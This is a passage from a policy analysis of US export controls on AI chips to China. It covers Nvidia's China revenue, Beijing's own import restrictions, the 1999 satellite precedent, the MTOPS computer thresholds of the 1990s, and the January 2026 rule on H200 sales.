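Senators from both parties take a similar view. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, summed up the bills she supports as "Don't send chips to China, don't send equipment to make those chips to China," according to Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland. The equipment ban matters because advocates of controls generally expect a lack of equipment to limit Chinese production more than a lack of customers does.

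### Chinese policy before 2022

The timing supports Feith's view of Beijing's intentions. The Chinese government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, set targets for replacing imported components. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in August 2019, three years before BIS restricted AI chips. But Washington had already cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018 and put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, so American pressure had some influence on Huawei's later chip plans.

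The list of industries shows that China can build a strong industry without being provoked by export controls, but controls could still speed one up. The list also contains only successes. A fair test would also include industries where Beijing had the same ambition and could import freely, but where China still depends on foreign suppliers.

Government plans also did little to change what private companies bought. In the year to January 2022, before the chip controls, 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from China. Chinese AI companies could have bought Ascend chips by then but mostly preferred Nvidia's. The controls gave them a commercial reason to reconsider.

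### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell briefly after the 2022 control and then rose to a record, which suggests that the control did not remove the leading seller that year. In 2025 Nvidia began counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of the customer's billing address, so the table gives both series. The older series comes from Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), which labels the periods as calendar years, although the amounts match Nvidia's financial years. The newer series comes from edgar.tools' *Segment Information* and, for 2026, from Nvidia's July report.

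| Financial year | China revenue by billing address | Share of total | China revenue by headquarters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | n/a | n/a |
| To January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21.5% | n/a | n/a |
| To January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| To January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| To January 2026 | $11.3 billion (nine months) | 7.6% | $19.7 billion | 9% |
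| Six months to July 2026 | n/a | n/a | $12.4 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's revenue from China, measured by billing address, almost tripled in the two years after January 2023. China's share of the total fell because sales elsewhere grew faster. Critics who cite the falling share as proof that the controls drove Nvidia out of China are confusing a smaller share with lower sales.

Huawei was building up its Ascend business during the same two years, so Chinese designers grew while Nvidia was selling more than ever. That fits Feith's view that demand was large enough for everybody. It also fits a weaker version of the feedback argument, since Nvidia was selling the reduced H20, which was easier for Huawei to compete with.

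The major change came in April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month (Nvidia, 2025). Washington began granting licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million from licensed H20 sales by the end of its financial year, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026).

Even after that, Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia. Customers with headquarters in China spent $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026. Licensed H200s brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, or under $0.9 billion, so these customers spent roughly $7 billion or more on other products. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres, including gaming cards, were $7.2 billion. Chinese customers can't have bought nearly all of those, so they must have bought other data-centre products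 for use or resale outside China. Nvidia warns that the headquarters figures don't show where the chips end up.

This weakens the first step of the feedback argument. A Chinese company that runs or rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia has less need to move its software to Ascend. The November 2026 rule on remote computing may change that by making such access harder, so a critic of the controls could reasonably expect it to help Huawei more than the earlier rules did.

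### Beijing's own restrictions

From August 2025, the Chinese government played a large part in keeping Nvidia out of its market. Observer reported that Beijing had banned the H20, citing security risks, and that Nvidia had reportedly halted production. Nvidia's quarterly report confirms that Washington granted licences for H20s and that Chinese restrictions then kept the company from selling its H20 inventory. In September 2025, China's antitrust regulator also issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them the weakened chips that American rules required.

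After President Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that the officials considered requiring companies to buy Chinese chips in order to import American ones. *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (Geo News, 2025) reports that buyers would have to explain why domestic suppliers couldn't meet their needs.

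Nvidia received its first H200 licences in February 2026 but made only a fraction of the shipments they allowed, and it took a $0.4 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October 2026 Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Financial Express reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that another 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland.

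On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She gave no reason. Sales to China were under political scrutiny in Washington. Huang had just resigned over a relationship with a woman suspected of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, and he returned as chief executive within days. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said that China had largely refused H200 deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

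Nvidia's halt is therefore poor evidence for either side, since it may reflect Beijing's refusals, fear of Congress, or both. The earlier refusals are better evidence because they show that Washington can't restore Nvidia's place in China simply by raising a threshold. A looser threshold now would therefore probably do little to slow Chinese designers.

The refusals don't show that Beijing would have kept Nvidia out if the controls had never existed. Between April and July 2025 Washington blocked the H20 and then promised to license it again. A government whose main chip supplier can be cut off this way has good reason to build up a domestic one, however good the imports are. The controls may already have pushed Beijing towards domestic chips, and ending a control may not reverse that. Feith suggests other reasons for the refusals, including that some officials may be holding out for Nvidia's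 better Blackwell chips and that some companies may already have them through smuggling or foreign data centres.

### Whether more customers mean more chips

Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so an extra order doesn't produce an extra chip this year. Extra orders can raise Huawei's prices and give its suppliers more money to expand, but the factories also need equipment, and having more customers doesn't get a Chinese memory maker the machines it is banned from buying. As long as that is true, extra revenue does little to produce better chips.

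Software is a more plausible channel. DeepSeek's engineers would have had much less reason to rewrite their code for Ascend chips if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they liked. Better software doesn't raise a chip's TPP, though, so the feedback could make Ascend chips much better substitutes for Nvidia's without bringing them any closer to the threshold.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about 35 per cent as much processing power as the chips Huawei may make in 2027 and 2028, which total roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If Beijing let the H200s in, the sales would reduce China's total processing power only if they cut Huawei's output in those two years by more than 35 per cent. Such a large cut seems unlikely while Huawei can sell everything it makes.

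This calculation leaves out the software effect and anything after 2028. It also counts only processing power, which understates the H200's value for running models. Even so, it shows that people who favour sales need to establish that imports would soon displace a large share of Chinese production.

The controls could also hurt American designers by cutting the revenue that pays for research. So far Nvidia shows little sign of this. It spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. It also said it was short of supply, so a chip it can't sell to China goes to another customer. The risk would grow if demand elsewhere fell.

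Few studies have directly measured how export controls affect innovation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 article critical of the race to loosen AI rules, cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation among affected firms. The sample is small, and finding no evidence of harm doesn't show that the controls sped up innovation.

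### The satellite precedent

Supporters of the feedback argument often point to commercial satellites. In 1999 Congress, fearing Chinese espionage, moved them from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's munitions list. Items on that list fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department had also controlled satellites before 1992, according to The Space Review.

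The drafters of the new law meant it to cover large communications satellites, but regulators applied it to components too, as Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same* explains. David Garner, a retired Air Force officer who helped draft the law, said in 2007 that "we didn't get it right".

A European manufacturer that used an American part now had to accept American restrictions on the finished satellite, including limits on launching it from China. Alcatel Space, a French company, responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts, which it marketed as "ITAR-free" from 2002. One of them, Apstar 6, launched on a Chinese rocket in 2005.

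The American share of the satellite market fell steeply. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cites a trade group's figure that it dropped from 75 to 45 per cent in nearly two years. Satellite Today (2000) reports that American firms won 75 per cent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, from 1995 to 1999, and 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* gives an American share of 63 per cent for 1996 to 1998 and 41 per cent for 2002 to 2005. According to The Space Review, Alcatel's share roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, from about 10 to over 20 per cent.

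These figures don't establish how much of the loss the control caused. The whole market shrank from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. Buyers also order few large satellites each year, so a handful of contracts can move the shares a lot. Much of the American decline came by 2000, two years before Alcatel began advertising ITAR-free satellites, so the ITAR-free design can't explain that early drop, though licensing delays may. If the longer-run shares measure the same market, Alcatel's gain of about 10 points accounts for less than half of the 22 points that American firms lost.

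Estimates of the money lost vary as widely. The Space Review, after talking to satellite executives, estimated the loss at $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that wanted looser rules, estimated $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, according to SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). In the association's own survey, reported by SpaceNews, more than 70 per cent of respondents said they had lost sales because of the controls. But companies can't always know why they lost a deal, and these respondents had an interest in blaming the rules.

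The satellites weren't fully independent of American suppliers either. The State Department refused to accept that they were ITAR-free and fined the American company Aeroflex $8 million for selling controlled components. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, dropped the line in 2013. Huawei's Ascend 910C also relied on foreign suppliers, using dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

The satellite case is still good evidence that a control can push foreign firms to design out American parts, but it applies less well to AI chips in China. Alcatel already built competitive satellites, could buy the tools it needed, and could sell to customers worldwide who were annoyed by the American rules. Huawei can't buy the best lithography machines and can't yet supply its home market. The AI Diffusion Rule would have been a closer parallel, because it also covered many countries that could have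 chosen another supplier. Nvidia similarly complained in its July report that licensing pushes customers in the Middle East and elsewhere towards alternatives.

Lewis also cites encryption. CEPA's *H200*, the version of his essay that the think tank CEPA published, says that foreign companies were displacing American software makers until Washington lifted its restrictions in 1999, and that American firms then came to dominate internet software. But foreign software companies could fill the gap quickly because copying software costs almost nothing, whereas chip designers need factories to make their products.

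### The question in S. 4456

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require the Secretary of Commerce to send Congress a strategy on AI competition, prepared with other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The strategy would have to include a finding on whether China would "cease or reduce its efforts" to make and use its own AI chips if Chinese companies could buy American ones. It would also have to estimate, where feasible, what restricted countries could do in AI if they relied only on their own chips and equipment. Commerce would have to refuse every licence for the covered chips until 14 days after Congress receives the strategy.

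Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence package, so it is likely to become law. A separate House bill, summarised in AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), would have the State Department's intelligence bureau report on how well the chip controls work.

Officials need to know how much Chinese chip production or software work would shrink for each batch of American chips, and how soon. Asking whether China would cease this work, rather than reduce it, would tell them very little, because Beijing almost certainly wouldn't abandon its chip industry in return for H200s.

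They could start by checking whether the companies that each received about 10,000 H200s in 2026 then ordered fewer Ascends or moved engineers off Ascend software. If Beijing did make them buy Chinese chips in return for import permission, their Ascend orders would reflect the government's requirement more than the companies' preferences.

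## Finding the range in which a threshold can work: the computer controls of the 1990s

A regulator can use forecasts of ordinary products and foreign designers to predict how long a threshold will last, but not to determine whether any threshold can work. American officials faced that question about computers in the mid-1990s, when engineers' workstations were catching up with the supercomputers that Washington kept from Russia and China. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored a study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), that developed a method for finding the range in which a threshold can work.

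Governments then rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure adopted in 1990 by CoCom, the Western export control alliance of the Cold War. The formula adjusts each processor's speed for the length of the numbers it handles and adds up the results, with some allowance for time lost exchanging data between processors. Like TPP, MTOPS is a theoretical peak that an engineer can calculate from the hardware alone.

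Goodman and colleagues started from the premises behind the Cold War controls: some military problems need a high-performance computer, some hostile countries have the skills to use one, and the machines have features that let governments keep track of them. A workable threshold lies between the performance of computers that anyone can get, which governments cannot keep track of, and the performance that the military problems need. If the lower limit ever passes the upper one, the government has no reason to keep the control.

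### The lower bound: what nobody can control

The lower bound is the performance of the most powerful Western computer whose spread nobody can control or of the most powerful computer available from the restricted countries' own makers, whichever is higher.

Some computers are easier for a government to control than others. Goodman and colleagues looked at a computer's size, the number sold, the price of the cheapest version, whether dealers sold it, and whether owners could upgrade it themselves. Companies' estimates of how many installed machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

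Silicon Graphics' Challenge servers failed on most of these points. The company had sold several thousand through a large network of dealers. In 1994 a version with two processors cost $128,000 and one with 18 cost $1.2 million. The owner of the small version could turn it into the large one by switching it off and adding circuit boards. A buyer could therefore import a machine below the threshold and upgrade it past that level without telling anyone, so the researchers rated each model at its maximum configuration, not as shipped.

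They also assumed that a model became uncontrollable two years after its release, once many were in use and a second-hand market had formed. That gave a lower bound of about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and they expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000. The two-year lag was a judgment. Manufacturers often made 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years, so a one-year lag was also plausible and would have brought each figure forward by a year.

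Computers from Russia, China and India didn't affect the result. China's Galaxy-II, which passed its state tests in 1992, performed 400 million operations per second, roughly 400 MTOPS. India's Param 8600 reached about 1,500 MTOPS the same year. India began building parallel computers partly because of American controls, whose safeguards kept scientists outside its weather bureau from using the bureau's imported Cray. This modestly supports the feedback argument, but the Param ran on Western processors, and by 1995 ordinary Western servers were almost three times as powerful as the Param.

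### The upper bound: what military users need

To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues asked military engineers to name the weakest computer they could do their work on. The engineers found this hard to answer because their current machine always seems barely adequate to them. But only the minimum matters for export controls. If a fighter was designed on a supercomputer but a workstation would have been enough, its design is no reason to control supercomputers.

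The minimum computing power needed for a given problem never rises. Once engineers have solved it on one computer, they can solve it on any comparable one, and better algorithms reduce the computing required. Engineers reportedly designed the F-22, then America's most advanced fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, Congressional Research Service, 2006). By 1995 the lower bound of the workable range was more than four times that.

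The traditional reasons for the controls had also weakened, because a country could design a simple nuclear weapon, or break many codes, on computers whose export nobody could control. The researchers found two groups of uses that still needed more powerful computers. One began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included radar imaging and the development of acoustic sensors. The other began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear explosions with data from past tests.

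The upper bound was much less certain than the lower one. The researchers had about three months. They reviewed some 700 Defense Department applications but could interview the engineers behind only a small fraction of them.

They set out the choices for 1995 as follows:

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Controls everything that can be controlled, but goes out of date in 1996 |
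| 5,000–7,000 | Gives up very few more military uses and lasts through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Gives up the radar and acoustic uses |
| 10,000–15,000 | Also puts the weather and nuclear simulation uses at risk |

The workable range therefore ran from about 4,200 to 7,000, and it was narrowing as the lower bound rose. Goodman and colleagues recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

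### The thresholds from 1992 to 2002

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier included China, Russia and India. Its threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, the top of the range the study favoured, and 2,000 for military buyers. The military threshold was less than half the lower bound, so the method implied that it would fail.

Two cases fit that prediction. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences. A Sun Microsystems computer sold by a Hong Kong distributor ended up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in 1997. McLoughlin and Fergusson, who report both cases, add that the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers in early 2002.

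The table combines their dates with those in *Export Controls* (2000), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in the third tier, and from August 2000 they also cover military buyers.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
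| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The first two figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest because they defined a "supercomputer", which needed special safeguards. Even weaker machines could need a licence for some countries.

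The later figures allow a better comparison with ordinary computers. Between January 1996 and August 2000 the threshold quadrupled, doubling every 2.3 years on average, the same rate at which Goodman and colleagues had expected the lower bound to rise between 1995 and 1997. But the US government left the threshold at 7,000 for three and a half years and then raised it three times in 13 months.

Over the next 16 months the threshold rose almost sevenfold, doubling about every six months. Processors improved much more slowly. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the Intel Itanium chip on which the 2002 threshold was based scored 6,500.

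The rest of the increase came from counting more processors in each machine. Officials had based the 28,000 threshold on an eight-processor computer that the industry expected to sell widely in early 2001. It performed at 26,000 MTOPS, or about 3,250 per processor. They based the 190,000 threshold on a 32-processor server, which works out to about 5,900 MTOPS per processor. Performance per processor had risen 1.8-fold, while the number of processors had quadrupled.

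The large servers were slow to appear. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that in 2002 GAO found only one of ten companies, Unisys, selling a 32-processor Itanium machine. Hewlett-Packard, the chip's biggest backer, had not gone beyond 16 processors. GAO concluded that the government had relied too heavily on evidence from computer companies and their trade associations. The companies knew the most about future products but also had the most to gain from a higher threshold.

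### Notifying Congress

In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, passed in November 1997, Congress tried to slow the increases and make the government justify them. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected in writing within 10 days, the exporter needed a licence.

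The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable computers, every military use of computers up to the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security.

Because of the waiting period, the notification level lagged behind the market. In July 1999 President Clinton announced that it would rise from 2,000 to 6,500, and the change took effect early in 2000. By the summer of 2000 a single mass-market processor scored well above 2,000, so under the old level an exporter would have had to notify the government about an ordinary desktop computer. That August Clinton announced a rise to 28,000, effective in February 2001. By then the eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 were due on the market, and he had already announced a licence threshold of 85,000.

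The reports to Congress also lacked detail. The 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study listed 172 military applications that engineers had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. The President's August 2000 report mentioned 22. GAO correctly found that this did not meet the law's requirement. The figure of 172 overstates what the United States gave up, however, because it is based on the computers engineers used, not the weakest ones that would have been enough.

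GAO's other criticisms are harder to answer. In February 2000, in an earlier report with the same main title, *Export Controls*, GAO noted that the government justified its increases by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but that neither law nor regulation defined these terms. Goodman and colleagues had offered a way to define both. Without definitions, nobody outside the government could check whether an increase was too large.

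The government also had not worked out which countries could use which computers for what. During the follow-up study, researchers had asked the national security agencies about this and received few answers. The Defense Department told GAO that it constantly assesses foreign militaries and that computers help with almost every military activity. If computers do help with almost every military activity, a list of 172 applications is of little use for choosing a threshold.

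### Indexing

Congress could instead have tied the threshold to a measure of the market, so that it rose without a new decision each time. An indexing clause in the Export Administration Act of 1979 already allowed the Commerce Department to provide for yearly increases in controlled performance levels, but did not require it to. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called the fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favoured indexing them. The government continued to raise them through separate decisions.

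GAO describes two later versions. Sandia National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, proposed that Commerce identify every six months which American processors had entered mass production, and then set the threshold at a multiple of one processor's performance. Other experts suggested using the Top 500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's most powerful computers, and requiring a licence for any machine powerful enough to make the list or reach a chosen rank.

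The first version would have tracked ordinary products, and the second the most advanced ones. Some experts doubted that the government could get reliable sales data or keep up with the market, and one official objected that an index of sales has nothing to do with national security. The official was right about the upper bound. An index can keep a threshold above the lower bound, but it will also raise it past the levels that matter for military uses unless somebody checks those uses. The effect of the rolling technical thresholds proposed for AI chips in 2025 and 2026 also depends on what they track.

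### Linking ordinary computers

Clustering, or connecting many ordinary computers, weakened the controls most. A licence threshold applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import any number of machines below it and join them with ordinary networking equipment and free software.

Goodman and colleagues anticipated this in 1995 but left clusters out of their lower bound. The networks of the day were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. Clusters worked well for tasks like processing many separate images, where each computer could handle its share alone, but badly for weather prediction, where the computers have to exchange results constantly. In the tests then available, few programs gained much speed from using more than about 12 machines.

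Five years later, clusters built from off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new 28,000 limit. The best commercial clusters achieved up to about a third of the performance of the best purpose-built parallel computers, and linking the machines added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost. GAO includes a photograph of a cluster at an Indian research centre, and notes that another Indian facility advertising clusters was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers linked to weapons programmes.

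Clusters had drawbacks. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, though GAO noted that this mattered less in India and China, where skilled labour was cheap. Some problems were also hard to split up, including battlefield tasks that need an immediate answer. Specialised supercomputers could still do these, and industry experts estimated their total market at about 300 machines a year. A control on those few machines could have lasted, but it would have needed a measure that, unlike MTOPS, could distinguish them from clusters.

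GAO listed 12 ideas for repairing or replacing the system. One was to control the equipment that links computers, but factories all over the world made it cheaply. Another was to rate a computer by the most processors its owner could install, as the 1995 study had done. That would have closed the upgrade loophole, but buyers could still have clustered computers. A third was to raise the threshold to whatever a cluster could achieve, which was then between 50,000 and 70,000 MTOPS. The threshold would have reflected more accurately what buyers could already achieve, but the government would have had to admit that the control no longer denied anyone that performance.

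In January 2001, a month after GAO's report, the government went beyond that level by raising the threshold to 85,000. President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls on these computers because they had no meaningful standard, but the 1998 act obliged him to keep them. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), the follow-up to the Stanford study from the university's security research centre, CISAC, did not go as far. It found that controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". The researchers had trouble finding any use that was extremely important, likely to interest a hostile country, and impossible on computers that country could already get.

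### Replacing MTOPS

In 1997, experts gathered by the Defense Department found that a computer's real performance could differ from its MTOPS score by a factor of two. By 2000, officials and manufacturers agreed that the measure was out of date, mainly because it left out how fast a processor could get data from memory and from other processors.

Agreeing on a replacement took until December 2005, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that succeeded CoCom in coordinating export controls, approved adjusted peak performance. This measures how many trillions of additions and multiplications a computer can do each second on numbers of 64 bits or more. McLoughlin and Fergusson warned that Congress might have to approve the switch, since the 1998 act set its reporting requirements in MTOPS. The United States adopted the new measure in 2006.

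The new measure was simpler, but it still left out memory and did not solve the problem of clusters. It was also too closely tailored to the scientific computing of its day to be useful for AI chips, which do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer. For TPP, BIS went back to adjusting for the length of the numbers, as MTOPS had.

### What carries over to AI chips

The same calculation gives a lower bound for AI chips, but the restricted country's own product now has the higher of the two figures. Huawei's Ascend 950, made in volume in China, has a TPP of 8,000, compared with about 6,700 for Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card. In 1995, the restricted country's product performed far below the ordinary Western one.

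A foreign laboratory designing an aircraft in 1995 needed only one powerful computer, so a single leak could defeat the control, whereas a company training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of chips. By the 1995 tests, Nvidia's data-centre chips would count as uncontrollable, because they are small, pass through many sellers and ship in the millions. Smugglers have taken large numbers into China. But a control that some chips get past can still leave Chinese companies with far fewer than they want, so the lower bound for an AI chip threshold should be based only on the performance that buyers can get in bulk.

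Clustering also works differently when processors are scarce. Russia, China and India could not make competitive processors in the 1990s either, but Western companies sold them by the million, so the size of a cluster depended mainly on the buyer's budget. Huawei links hundreds of Ascends for the same reason that Indian engineers linked workstations, but it can link only as many as it can make, and its output is small compared with Nvidia's. A limit on total computing power would have been hopeless for desktop computers, but it is at least conceivable for AI chips.

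The upper bound is the hardest part to apply to AI chips. Each military problem in the 1995 study required a minimum amount of computing power, which a country either had or lacked. The American aim since 2022, "as large a lead as possible" in Sullivan's words, has no such minimum, because a laboratory with more chips can always train a larger model or serve more users. Under that aim, setting the threshold anywhere above the lower bound gives up some of the lead, and officials have to decide how much.

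Specific uses, such as surveillance or weapons design, do have minimum computing requirements that officials could look for. Gupta, Walker and Reddie propose training models for harmful tasks on restricted hardware, which would update the 1995 interviews and improve on them by replacing engineers' opinions with tests. The tests would probably show that many of these tasks need only a modest number of chips that China already has, just as most military applications in 1995 needed less computing power than the lower bound. The case for controlling AI chips would then rest mainly on uses that need enormous numbers of them.

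The upper bound is also more expensive to set than the lower one. Goodman and colleagues thought officials could update the lower bound each year from product literature, trade publications and sales estimates. For the upper bound, they suggested that people who wanted looser controls should pay part of the cost of showing that a military use no longer required a restricted computer. Nvidia has the engineers to do that for AI chips, but BIS would need its own engineers to check the results.

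## Choosing a reference point for today's AI chips

Under the range method, a threshold for AI chips in late 2026 could lie anywhere between the 8,000 TPP of Huawei's Ascend 950 and the 140,000 of Nvidia's Rubin. Officials can choose a number by tying it to the American frontier, to the best chip that the restricted country makes in volume, or to a capability they consider dangerous in itself.

### What each reference point is for

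A government that wants to keep a gap can set the threshold a fixed number of generations, or a fixed percentage, behind the best American chip. That chip's performance is easy to look up because Nvidia publishes its specifications. The threshold rises whenever Nvidia releases a better chip, even if Chinese chips have not improved.

A government that wants to keep foreign customers dependent can sell them chips slightly better than those they can buy at home. According to Khawam, David Sacks reasoned this way, arguing that Washington has more leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips. This approach ties the threshold to Huawei's progress, so officials need estimates of Huawei's production, which are hard to make. Customers also have to trust the supply. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January 2026 that "the purpose of importing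 is to catch up better", which suggests that China does not intend to stay dependent.

The same reference point suits a government that wants to withhold as much as it usefully can, since refusing to sell a chip that Huawei already matches denies buyers nothing. The two governments would disagree about the margin. The one that wants to attract buyers would set the threshold clearly above the Chinese chip, and the other would set it level with that chip.

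If the aim is to deny a particular use, the threshold should depend on how much computing power that use needs, regardless of what Nvidia or Huawei sells. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2022 and 2023 controls this way, as denying China chips "critical for military advantage". But its threshold of 4,800 is 4 per cent below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, so BIS apparently based the number on that chip rather than on a use.

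### The January 2026 rule

BIS also set its next thresholds to fit a product. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, and five weeks later BIS published the rule that allowed the sales. Chips qualify for case-by-case review if they have a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples but did not explain how it reached either figure.

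BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above AMD's MI325X, the faster of the two chips it meant to allow. The MI325X has a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, a TPP of roughly 20,900. The limit is less than half a per cent higher.

To get the more favourable review, an exporter has to certify several things to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

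- The sale will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and chip factories will not divert capacity from products for American users.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will not exceed 50 per cent of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons work, and nobody barred from receiving them will get remote access.
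- The buyer screens its own customers and secures its site. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to users it has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory will test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch, and it checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed against the application. BIS set no limit on memory capacity or link speed, so a chip with very fast links can still qualify if the exporter describes it accurately.

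The supply condition would be severe if BIS read it strictly. Nvidia has told investors that it cannot meet demand, and a factory that makes new H200s could use much of the same capacity for newer chips. Selling chips already in stock would not use that capacity. The condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. The Senate passed it, but Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

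### Commercial availability

In its summary of the rule, BIS wrote that the new policy covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. That restriction would stop manufacturers from designing new products to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20. The binding text contains no such cutoff date. It requires exporters to report how many units they have shipped in the United States and to explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

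The cap on shipments has some of the same effect. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap would be zero. But a company could launch a new chip with a TPP of 20,900 in both countries and then ship China up to half as many as it sold in the United States, and each new chip would have its own allowance.

The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would close this gap with a cutoff date. According to Khawam, Commerce would have to refuse a licence for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that reached the bill's lower performance thresholds. Older chips such as the H200 could still go to China, but only after Congress had 30 days to object. A company would then gain nothing by designing a new chip just below the higher threshold, though it could still design one below the lower threshold.

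### The government's reasons and the critics' answer

BIS gave reasons that fit more than one aim. In the rule, it cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, which is an argument about the gap between the two countries. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), Under Secretary Kessler argued that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, which is closer to the argument about dependence. The ban on military buyers is meant to deny military use of the chips.

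Critics doubted that BIS could enforce the conditions. Khawam reports that Janet Egan and James Sanders, of the Center for a New American Security, saw "significant verification challenges", because buyers can redirect chips once the chips are inside China. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely customers, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that Washington should sell China no AI chips at all. The aim of denial leads to the same conclusion if nobody can check what a buyer does with the chips.

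Critics also objected to the quantity, estimating that the cap would admit nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Measured by TPP, that is roughly as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and nearly double what Huawei can make without imported memory.

The cap is also a total since each product's launch, so it does not renew every year. Because American customers have mostly moved on to newer chips, the H200 allowance will hardly grow.

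### What Washington licensed and what arrived

Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten had the full allowance, the licences would cover a million chips, slightly more than the critics' estimate of the cap.

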